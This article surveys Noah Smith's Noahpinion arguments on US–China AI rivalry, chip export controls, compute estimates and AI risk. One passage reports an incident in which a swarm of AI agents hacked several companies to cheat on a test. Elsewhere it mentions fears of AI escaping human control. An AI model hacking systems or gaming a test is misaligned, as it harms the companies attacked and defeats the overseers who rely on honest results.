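# Noah Smith's Noahpinion on US–China AI competition and semiconductor export controls

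## Noah Smith, the chip controls and the positions he has taken

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a newsletter on economics and public policy. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced computer chips and the machines that make them out of China. Export controls are government rules that forbid selling listed goods abroad or require a licence to do so. Smith has defended these controls under two presidents. His main argument is that China can now out-produce America in a long war, and that a technological lead is the remaining deterrent to one.

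Smith holds a doctorate in economics from the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote columns for Bloomberg. He lived in Japan for years and has written a book on its economy. Since October 2026 he has also had a side job at Coral Capital, a Japanese venture-capital firm involved in defence technology. He described the job in *Roundup #90* (2026) as a few blog posts and some introductions. Smith tends to favour new technology and industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he wrote that humanity should see how far it can go with technology and not choose to stagnate. In *How we'll know if Trump is going to sell America out* (December 2024), he called the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, the most important thing the country had done for its industrial base in over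 half a century.

Smith claims no technical knowledge of AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in January 2025, he wrote in Noahpinion that, "not being an AI expert", he could not judge which chips the company had used or what the training had cost. He makes the economic and strategic arguments himself but relies on specialists for the engineering, quoting them at length, so the technical parts of his case are about as reliable as their numbers.

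### The chips and the two kinds of control

Training an AI model (building it from data) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests) both require an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can run at the same time. *But China?* (O'Byrne, 2026) explains why graphics chips suit this work. Nvidia, an American company, designed them to do thousands of small calculations at once for video games, and AI researchers found that their work needed the same kind of mathematics. Nvidia had also written CUDA, software for programming its chips, and a generation of researchers learned on it, so switching to another supplier is slow and expensive. Data centres brought in about 90% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion of revenue in its 2026 financial year.

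Nvidia designs its processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures them. A foundry makes chips that other firms design. To print the finest patterns, it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Smith points out in *America's chip export controls are working* (Noahpinion, 2 January 2026) that ASML needs ultra-smooth mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. China's nearest equivalents to Nvidia and TSMC are Huawei, which designs AI processors, and SMIC, a foundry that has no EUV machines. A government that wants to limit China's compute, the computing power available for training and running models, can therefore withhold finished processors, chipmaking machinery, or both.

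Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (29 April), bases his argument on the distinction between equipment controls, which keep machines such as ASML's from China's chip industry, and AI-chip controls, which keep processors such as Nvidia's Blackwell line from China's AI industry. He sees very little debate about the equipment. He supposes that a few people in the Trump administration would probably love to sell EUV machines to China, but that others are silencing them. The active debate is about the processors, and he thinks it exists only because the equipment controls worked so well. In his January post, he argued that China cannot match American chip production, largely because it lacks the machines, so American processors would add a great deal to what its AI companies have. If SMIC could match TSMC, few people outside Nvidia would care whether China was allowed to buy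 Nvidia's chips.

In that January post Smith was much less sure that the equipment controls were safe. He expected ASML's executives to use reports of a Chinese EUV prototype to lobby Trump for permission to sell, and he thought the administration would probably fall for it. He had therefore expected the consensus he described in April to break. Chip-design software, computing time rented in another country, and chips that a foreign foundry makes for a Chinese designer fit neither of his two categories well, and Washington has written rules on all three since the start of 2025.

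### Rules and posts, October 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rules in October 2022, covering both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. By then, Washington had also barred Nvidia from selling two of its best processors, the A100 and H100, to Chinese companies, according to *US restricts GPU sales to China*, a forum analysis from the time. Much of the system relied on licences, and critics complained early on that officials could simply grant them. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would press BIS on its decisions.

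Nvidia responded with versions of its processors that stayed within the limits by having slower connections between chips. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those versions too. Noahpinion quotes the analysts Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who say that real restrictions on AI chips began only with this second step. The date matters when judging the policy because Chinese data centres kept running the chips they had bought before then.

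On 2 December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration tightened the export controls again. The main measures restricted high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors) and two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment, and blacklisted 140 more firms and organisations. Smith described the update as denying China many of the best AI chips, which is imprecise.

That same month, Smith argued that the fate of the export controls would show whether Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, meant to stand up to China. He called them "pretty much a pure test" because so little else would constrain Trump's choice. A president can lift the controls without Congress, and few voters were watching. He dismissed tariffs, by contrast, as theatre. He also had a precedent in mind, since Trump had dropped export controls on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in his first term,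 reportedly as a personal favour to Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a commentary on the debate that Smith scored in April 2026, argues that Congress should step in because presidents have this freedom. If the limits were written into law, a president could tell Xi that he had no power to lift them.

The test allowed only for keeping the controls or cancelling them, but a president can also loosen one part while tightening another. This weakness became apparent within months.

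In January 2025, DeepSeek released models that performed about as well as the leading American ones and cost less to make. Opponents of the export controls took this as proof that the controls had failed. Smith argued that the controls were still worth having because America could keep hardware from China, even though it could not do the same with algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. In May 2025, under Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

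The test produced no clear result during the rest of 2025. In April the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits. In May it added controls on chip-design software and chipmaking chemicals, and Smith credited it with closing a major gap in Biden's policy. By mid-July it had lifted the software controls and assured Nvidia that it would license H20 sales, but it kept the equipment controls. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

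Smith (2025) responded on 16 July in *Trump is enabling Chinese power*, arguing that an incompetent and self-interested administration was removing obstacles to Chinese power, through its tariffs on allies and cuts to research as much as through its chip policy. He quoted the test he had set in December, when he wrote that cancelling the controls would be the strongest possible signal of an intent to abandon resistance to China. But he judged the result more gently than that test implied, calling it "a narrower capitulation", which he attributed to China's hold over rare-earth minerals and perhaps to lobbying by Nvidia. This account is probably fairer, but it implies that the controls can change for reasons that have little to do with a president's view of China.

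In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a processor almost six times as powerful as the H20. Smith replied in a post on 2 January 2026, arguing that the controls were working and that selling H200s would give away a lead that helps to deter a war over Taiwan. He dropped his earlier, gentler reading of Trump and concluded that Trump "does not care about staying ahead of China in the AI race". The post also mistakenly describes the H20 sales as a rumour that the administration backed away from under criticism. In July 2025 Smith had quoted Bloomberg's report that officials had promised Nvidia the licences.

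### From the Huang debate to a cooler view of China

In April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued over chip sales with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Smith thought Huang's case contradicted itself. Huang said that China already had the compute to train the strongest models, because it could combine larger numbers of older chips, but he also said that a shortage of compute had led Chinese researchers to invent clever algorithms. Smith could not assess the engineering, so he argued from prices. Nvidia was earning up to $120 billion a year in profit, mostly on AI chips, and he reasoned that its customers would hardly pay so much if cheap older chips worked equally well. This is a good argument that better chips are worth something to whoever has them, but it doesn't show how far China falls behind without them. Smith himself allowed that Patel's side rested on a lot of assumptions.

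By September, a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic had put the danger of AI on the national news, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) argued that both the sceptics and China had to become "properly scared" of AI. Twenty months earlier, after DeepSeek, he had called the go-slow approach to AI safety doomed because American laws would slow only American companies. That objection would presumably be weaker if China were scared of AI.

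The largest shift in Smith's position came on 7 November and left him less alarmed than he had been in his January post. In *Why I'm becoming a China bear*, Smith (2026) gave three reasons for expecting less of China: AI is ending the kind of economy that the country had organised itself to win, its push to capture all high-tech manufacturing is reaching its limits, and its politics are deteriorating under Xi. He explained that he had been a hawk because he expected China to succeed, and that doubt was making him more of a dove. He still considers export controls good, but he no longer feels the "desperate urgency", and such measures now "feel more like an insurance policy". Four days later, in *India is quietly doing great*, Smith (2026) repeated that he was increasingly sceptical of China's ability to seize the lead in AI.

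### The rule of November 2026

About a week after that, the Trump administration made what Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* ranks as its biggest move on technology controls since Trump's return to office. On 15 November, BIS announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comments are collected, and it came into force on the 19th. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump was days from meeting Xi in Shenzhen, and Nvidia faced a scandal over a customer in Singapore that investigators suspected of supplying Chinese users.

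The first of the rule's three main provisions covers remote access, or renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among sites. Operators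 already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning resale or smuggling to buyers barred from having them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expected the rule to bring much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

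The third provision concerns foreign foundries and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. Under an earlier rule, a foundry or packaging company that receives an advanced design from a designer without US approval must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor. The new rule limits the ways the company can rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

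Chinese companies still have some legal routes to advanced chips. Washington now restricts the renting of chips such as the H200 abroad but still licenses their direct sale to China. Rhodium Group treats withdrawing the H200 licences as a step that a tougher policy might still take. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, and they expect further legislation.

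Smith's post on China's prospects appeared more than a week before the rule, so it cannot be a comment on it. On 18 November, Smith opened *Roundup #91* (2026) with a joke about shadowy billionaires who grow rich by illicitly selling AI technology to America's enemies. The joke names nobody and takes no position on the rule. On 4 December, in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he wrote that the most pressing issue facing humanity is the danger that people will use AI to make deadly pathogens.

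## Why Smith thinks the United States must stay ahead in AI

Smith wants America to keep its lead in AI mainly because he thinks the lead makes China less likely to start a war over Taiwan. He made the argument in a few paragraphs of his January 2026 post in Noahpinion, as an answer to opponents of the chip controls who ask why such a lead is worth having. It has five premises:

1. China can out-manufacture the United States, so it would probably win a long conventional war.
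2. America could therefore expect to win only a short, limited war, and only through better technology.
3. Advanced chips, and the AI that runs on them, underlie that technology.
4. Xi Jinping holds back mainly because he might lose, which would cost him power and possibly his life.
5. Five or ten years of delay would be valuable. A less bellicose leader might replace Xi, an ageing population might lose its appetite for war, or India might grow enough to balance China in Asia.

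Smith concludes that selling H200s to China makes a third world war "a bit more likely in the next decade".

Most of the evidence concerns manufacturing. Tobin (2025) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's share of the world's gross manufacturing output rose from about 9% in 2001 to 35% in 2020. In 2020 America had 12%, and America, Japan and Germany together had 22%. In *Manufacturing is a war now*, a late 2024 essay that Asia Times republished, Smith relies on a forecast from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, that China will account for 45% of world manufacturing by 2030, up from 6% in 2000. He infers that even the whole world united might not beat China in a long war of production.

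Peacetime output includes a lot of clothing and furniture, so it is only a rough guide to how many missiles a country could build. Smith gives small drones as a more direct example. He expects both sides to use up much of their stocks in the first few weeks of a war, after which the side that can make more would win, as in Ukraine. Chinese companies dominate the market for commercial drones and the batteries that power them.

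In the January post, Smith leaves nuclear weapons out of his argument from factories to a short war. He had written in the Asia Times essay that an America unable to resupply its forces would have to either lose or escalate to nuclear war, and he counted both as defeat. Fear of escalation presumably restrains Xi whether or not America leads in AI.

Smith pointed out in Noahpinion in December 2024 that chips run modern weapons, from missiles to fighter jets. But the processors in dispute go into data centres, so the case for withholding them depends on what AI models can do in a war. Smith admits that he is guessing about this. In January 2026 he wrote that it was "not clear how LLMs will be used for military applications" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and suggested that they might coordinate drone swarms or carry out large-scale hacking. He is more confident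 about AI in general, which includes the software that lets a drone steer itself. In December 2024 he wrote that it was becoming "an essential weapon of war", and the title of Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* largely presupposes this.

Smith's account of Xi's motives is also conjecture. The benefits of delay are conjecture too, apart from the ageing of China's population, since Xi's successor could be more aggressive.

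Smith's argument can hold despite much of this uncertainty, because he thinks the uncertainty itself deters an attack. Xi only has to suspect that America's AI might somehow defeat one. But deterrence then depends on what Chinese leaders believe. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind America's while putting AI into factories, robots and drones faster. He thinks the gap doesn't worry Beijing much because it does not really believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If he is right, an American lead in models frightens Xi less than Smith supposes. Against this, Smith cites the Chinese government's repeated calls to end the controls. These show that it wants the chips, but it could want them for commercial reasons.

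### Rebuilding quantity and protecting quality

Smith pairs the export controls with industrial policy. In December 2024 he wrote that America probably could not out-manufacture China "even with all the tariffs and industrial policies in the world", so it needed better weapons to make up for having fewer. In the same post he argued that the United States and its allies still had to narrow the manufacturing gap, and in *Manufacturing is a war now* he proposed doing so through tariffs, subsidies and a common market that excludes China.

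Smith thinks tariffs can stop a sudden surge of subsidised Chinese goods from destroying an industry, as happened to American solar-panel makers in the 2010s. But they cannot create factories, and they don't help American manufacturers in the much larger market abroad. He also thinks Trump targets them badly. A tariff on all Chinese goods moves the exchange rate, which cancels part of the effect, so taxing Chinese clothing and televisions weakens the protection for cars, chips and batteries. Tariffs on Canada and Mexico raise the price of parts that American factories need.

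Smith credits Biden's industrial policies with a boom in factory construction. The boom was concentrated in the industries Biden subsidised, although almost all the money was private. Smith complains that permitting rules and contract conditions slowed the work, and he thinks progressives are complacent about delays because they treat industrial policy as a jobs programme. He argues that a common market with allies would give companies outside China enough customers to produce on a scale comparable to China's. Neither party was offering one, since Trump was threatening allies with tariffs and Democrats opposed agreements such as the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

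That three-part strategy does not include export controls. Smith introduces them in the December post as a way to preserve the American advantage in quality while the country slowly works on quantity. He says the controls slow China's chip industry but does not claim they will kill it. They do not increase American output or affect China's position in drones and batteries.

In a footnote to the Asia Times essay, Smith writes that China is now technologically level with other major nations "in almost every area". If so, America can make up for its smaller output with better technology only in the few fields where it still leads, and he names semiconductors as the one that matters. This explains why he defends one policy, export controls, so fiercely. If America lost its lead in chips, little else would support the deterrent he describes.

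In January 2026 Smith raised the possibility that the controls could also limit how many chips China produces. If Chinese AI companies could buy only Chinese chips, they might push their suppliers towards designs that suit the home market but sell poorly elsewhere, a pattern known as Galapagos syndrome. China's chip industry would then stay smaller than it might have been. But the same isolation would give Huawei the home market to itself.

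### From a better model to a military advantage

The weakest part of the deterrence argument is the step from better AI to success in battle. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in an essay that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges him to explain how a marginal advantage in models becomes domination. A country might have the best model while its rival has more AI at work in factories and vehicles. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. The advantage has to work reliably outside a benchmark, overcome the other side's countermeasures, and last beyond the next model release. The country also has to obtain the minerals and build the drones.

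Smith claims less than Amodei. His argument requires only a lead that makes Beijing hesitate, which is much less than domination, so he can leave some of these questions open. But the point about building drones weakens his case, because he says himself that China makes most of them. Software for coordinating a swarm would help America only while its stock of drones lasted. Large-scale hacking is the stronger of his two examples because it requires no factories.

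Smith's argument also depends on the lead lasting five or ten years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, even though Washington kept tightening its controls over that period. This should not surprise Smith much, since he argued in Noahpinion after DeepSeek's release that any well-funded team could build a good language model, and put his hopes in hardware for that reason. On that reasoning, the lasting advantage is in compute, which limits both how good a country's best AI agent is and how many agents it can run at once. A large number of agents might be just what a hacking campaign needs. But in his January 2026 post, Smith describes the deterrent as having clearly better AI, which is a different advantage.

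Other defenders of strict controls expect much more from a lead. They speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that a Lowy Institute commentary traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) disputes this argument. It says that blocking access to the best chips might have made sense if superintelligence were imminent, because a delay of a few years would have let American companies get there first. But it finds that progress has plateaued and that models have become hard to tell apart, so strict controls would mostly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market.

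Smith values an American lead in AI as one more reason for Xi to wait, so he would want it even if AI improved slowly. His argument does not depend on superintelligence. In January 2025 he dismissed as "pure science fiction" the idea that its arrival would immediately set off a cyberwar between America and China.

The plateau ended within the year. By September 2026, as Smith noted, AI had solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, which the best mathematicians had failed to solve for almost a century. In December Rhodium Group described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as central to the debate over technology controls. The Brookings reasoning supports strict controls now that its factual premise is reversed. Its warning about lost sales still applies, though Smith replies that China will replace American chips as soon as it can,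 whatever the United States sells it.

### The danger of a closing window

An American lead could also bring on the war that Smith wants to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics about what China might do if its leaders came to believe that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became lasting.

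Smith comes closest to an answer in a footnote to his January 2025 post. He pointed out that America had the atomic bomb from 1945 and the Soviet Union only from 1949, and that America did not use those four years to destroy its rival. He expected America to show the same restraint with superintelligence, after which China would get the technology too. But the footnote is about an attack by the country in front, and FP Analytics was worried about an attack by the one falling behind. The precedent still helps Smith a little, because the Soviet Union did not strike either. However, the Soviet Union was catching up, and the chip controls are meant to stop China from doing that.

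Smith's reasons for valuing delay strengthen the worry that an American lead could push Xi to act early. If China's ageing and India's growth will weaken Beijing's position over the next decade, Xi already has a reason not to wait, and a growing American lead in AI gives him another. However, UNIDO forecasts that China's share of manufacturing will keep rising until 2030, which would give him a reason to wait. Worsening prospects would also tempt Xi to act only if he thought he could win now, and Smith's central argument is that Xi is not sure he can. The lead may therefore deter Xi as long as he doubts his chances today, but become dangerous if he grows confident about the present and pessimistic about the future.

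The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain, so a war there would threaten the American AI industry. Existing data centres would presumably keep running, which may be enough for the short war Smith has in mind. In a long war, America would be outproduced by China and would also lose its source of new chips.

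### Slowing down when China might not

Smith's views on AI safety have changed more than his views on the controls. In January 2025, he called go-slow safety rules doomed because they would bind only American companies. He had two attempts at regulation in mind. Biden's executive order had required developers of advanced models to test them and report the results to the government, and a California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made companies liable if their AI caused a major disaster. Smith left room for safety work that would not slow American companies, such as government-funded research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human needs.

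Writers disagree about how much such rules slow companies down. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that the safety tests in recent American bills might cost a company $25 million, against at least $25 billion to train a coming model. People at AI labs told him that complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, these costs would shrink a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Selling advanced chips to China would shrink it far more, so he thought anyone worried about the race should worry about exports first. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that his estimate holds only if the evaluators' work stays separate from the rest of the company's. Alexander's figures fairly answer Smith's complaint about reporting requirements, but they do not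 cover legal liability, which Smith thought slowed companies more, or a deliberate slowdown of the whole industry.

In December 2025 Smith was still "not very afraid" that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He was more afraid of AI a few months later, when he admitted in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had failed to foresee AI agents that write and run software by themselves. His greatest fear was that a terrorist would use such agents to design and release deadly viruses. He also doubted that laboratories, in China or elsewhere, would keep people involved in biological research once full automation made the labs more competitive.

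In an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%. Earlier, he would have said perhaps 1% for a collapse. The 10% figure is rough. He had argued with several chatbots until they raised their own estimates from 1.5% to 10%, and he had seen a cluster of expert forecasts around the same value. He is worried because he expects AI to become extremely powerful before it has stable aims, so that for some years it will carry out whatever a malicious person asks. A lead over China offers little protection against such misuse.

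In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot do so unless China does, and China won't. In January 2025 Smith took China's refusal as a fact that settled the matter. By September 2026, when he called for frightening China, he was treating it as an attitude that fear might change, and he had come to think the danger much greater. He still assumed that American restraint depends on Chinese restraint, since otherwise frightening China would not be worth the trouble. He also still supported export controls.

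Smith had already told Shapira that people rarely grasp a large danger until a small version of it happens, and that he found it reassuring when AI agents misbehaved because the incidents served as a warning. In September he listed one such incident, in which a swarm of agents hacked several companies to cheat on a test, among the possible reasons for the public's sudden alarm.

It is hard for the United States to keep its lead while also agreeing with China to slow down. According to Bauschard, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so the chip controls would give America more time for caution by widening its lead. That works while America acts alone. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to use "the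 threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Smith's deterrence argument requires China to stay behind for at least five years. The United States would probably have to give up part of that lead to get a mutual slowdown, unless the threat of tighter controls were enough to win China's agreement.

China was showing some alarm about AI by November 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that month that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. Trump said after meeting Xi that the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting gives little detail about them. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". It seems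 to jacquesthibs that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, which is less fear than Smith was hoping for.

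## What the estimates of computing power and chip production show

Smith's argument depends on America's lead in compute being large and hard to close, and he relies on other people's figures for both. In his January 2026 Noahpinion post, he quotes *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, the H100 and H200. The report estimates that with no American chip sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

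If the United States obtains 100 units of new compute in the year with or without the sales, China gets about 2 to 5 units without them and about 15 to 83 with them. The range with sales runs from a large American lead to almost none. The estimate is good evidence that sales would help China, but how much they would help is very uncertain.

### How the institute counted

The Institute for Progress converts every chip into equivalents of the B300, the best processor in Nvidia's newer Blackwell line. It estimates China's own output at only 1–2% of American production in 2026, because Chinese factories can make few advanced processors and little of the high-bandwidth memory they need. For the sales scenarios, it assumes that Chinese companies would spend about as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwells. An H200 gives about 70% as much training compute per dollar as a Blackwell,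 but a Chinese company could still build a training cluster as powerful as an American one by spending about 50% more. In some of the institute's nine scenarios, chip supply is tight and H200s for China displace Blackwells meant for America, so the American amount doesn't stay at 100.

Much of the remaining spread comes from number formats. An AI chip can store each number in 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less accurate. A B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the H200 and Huawei's chips cannot calculate in FP4. America's lead therefore depends on whether its AI companies learn to use the faster format. When the institute wrote, those companies were not yet getting FP4's full speed when training large models.

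The institute treats about 70% of American compute as able to use FP4. Tripling the speed of that 70% makes the American total 2.4 times as large, and 2.4 times 21 is about 50. Almost the whole distance from 21 to 49 is therefore a matter of how to count American chips. The range contains next to no uncertainty about how many chips China can make, so 21 is not a cautious minimum. Matching the formats also narrows the effect of sales:

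| Format that American companies use | China's units without sales or smuggling | China's units with unrestricted H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | about 5 | 25 to 77 |
| FP4 | about 2 | 15 to 48 |

*China's share for every 100 American units. The 77 becomes 83 with the figure in the institute's summary, which is 1.2 times where its detailed section has 1.3.*

The comparison also treats smuggling inconsistently. The figure without sales assumes none, but the scenarios with sales include some smuggled Blackwells. Nanos and colleagues count more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, so smuggling was substantial. Without sales, America's lead would therefore have been smaller than 21 to 49 times, and Smith blames the H200 decision for some of the loss that smuggling would have caused anyway.

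Sales were also restricted. In March the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule Washington issued in January could allow the sale of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the computing power of everything China could make that year. Adding those chips to China's own 2 to 5 units would give it roughly 10 to 24. That would help China's AI companies a great deal, but America would still have four to ten times as much computing power.

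Other estimates of Chinese production are also low. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, after 800,000 in 2025, which was double the highest public estimate. Even then, Huawei would produce about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

### A year's chips and all the chips in use

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated much smaller leads. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. This raises the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the lead is 17 times if China's chip factories expand slowly and 5 times if they expand well.

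These figures are compatible with the institute's, which cover a single year's production. Rhodium compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can reach, including older chips and rented ones, and such totals change slowly. If America has 100 units in use and China has 17, America is about six times ahead. If America then adds 100 in a year and China adds 3, the totals become 200 and 20, so America leads by over thirty times in new chips but only ten times overall.

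Rhodium also modelled a deal in which Trump lets Chinese firms rent compute through the big American cloud companies. Under that deal, America would have 5 times China's computing power in 2030 if China's factories do badly and 3 times if they do well. For every 100 American units, China would therefore have about 20 or 33, compared with about 6 or 20 under strict enforcement. Strict enforcement reduces China's total by 13 or 14 units, and so does poor performance by its factories.

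The comparison is rough because the American total may differ between the scenarios, but it supports Smith's view that the equipment controls matter as much as the argument over Nvidia's sales. It also shows a limit to his case, since even strict AI-chip controls leave China with a fifth of America's compute by 2030 if it learns to make chips in large numbers.

### From compute to better models

Smith wrote in January that a shortage of compute was the main reason Chinese models were worse. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead in November 2026 at roughly seven times China's compute, close to Rhodium's figure, and six to nine months in model quality. He thinks the compute gap is still widening and that Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

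A sevenfold advantage in compute apparently gives American labs a lead of less than a year. Wang credits China's engineers with better algorithms and with distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a possible gap of up to nine months and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. Some of the present gap may therefore come from the crackdown rather than from chips. Nine months is longer than the two to three months Asia Society estimated, but American companies would still have to keep renewing that lead to deter China for the five or ten years Smith wants.

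### Whether older chips would do

In his debate with Patel, Jensen Huang rejected the premise that China is short of compute. He thought it had plenty to train a model like Mythos, an Anthropic system with a reputation for hacking. Smith quotes him suggesting that Chinese companies use four or ten times as many chips and saying they could "just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". Names such as 7nm and 5nm refer to generations of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced. TSMC makes the H200 with a 4nm process.

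Smith's reply rests on the prices Nvidia can charge, which show only that newer chips are cheaper or faster to use, and older ones might still do the job. It takes 36 servers of V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, to match the peak speed of one server of B300s. At the server prices in the institute's report, the 36 servers cost about 3.3 times as much to rent, and they draw about eight times the electricity. (Part of the gap arises because the V100s calculate in 16 bits and the B300s in 8.) An American company would choose the B300s, but a Chinese company that could not buy them might accept the extra cost, especially with a subsidy. China is not short of electricity either. According to Wang, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States.

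Chris McGuire, a firm defender of the controls who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, concedes Huang's technical point. He explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that government analysts had assumed China could combine its chips without losing any performance. Total computing power is then the quality of the chips multiplied by their number, and he thinks China cannot make enough of them. He calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia's output. If 30% of them survived fabrication and 75% of those survived packaging, rates he considered generous, Huawei would need 11 million wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. TSMC produces about 17 million a year. McGuire also expected China to run short of memory before processors, because Washington had cut off its foreign supply of high-bandwidth memory.

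This is a much better answer to Huang than Smith's argument from prices, but it doesn't settle whether China could train one model like Mythos, which needs far less computing power than Nvidia's whole output. McGuire allowed that China might support a single competitive AI company if it gave that company everything. Huang may be right about one model but wrong about an industry that has to train many models and serve hundreds of millions of users. Smith has some direct evidence about the industry, noting that leading Chinese AI companies have publicly said a compute shortage is holding back their models.

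### What SMIC can make

Huang also said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but very few of the chips it makes are useful for AI. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes SMIC as the country's only 7nm-class foundry. Most of Smith's evidence that the equipment controls work is about SMIC.

Smith gives two dates for SMIC's 7nm chips. In January 2026 he wrote that China announced them in 2022, while Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?* connects them to a Huawei phone that went on sale on 29 August 2023. The dates fit different products. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, SMIC was shipping 7nm chips designed for a single task around the time of the first controls in 2022, and it used an improved process for the phone's processor in 2023. Both products were well beyond the limit Washington set in 2022, which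 the Lowy Institute puts at 14 to 16nm.

Smith answers that SMIC could make such chips, but not well. Quoting his own post from 2024, he wrote that its yield, the share of chips from a production run that work, was poor. In a study of the phone processor, SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC's yield was good and that part of the chip performed about as well as the same part made on a more advanced Samsung process. But in its study of the export controls, the firm described yields on advanced processors, especially large ones, as "rumored to be poor". Both studies may be right, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. Smith's claim is therefore more convincing for AI processors than for phone processors, though it rests partly on rumour in both cases.

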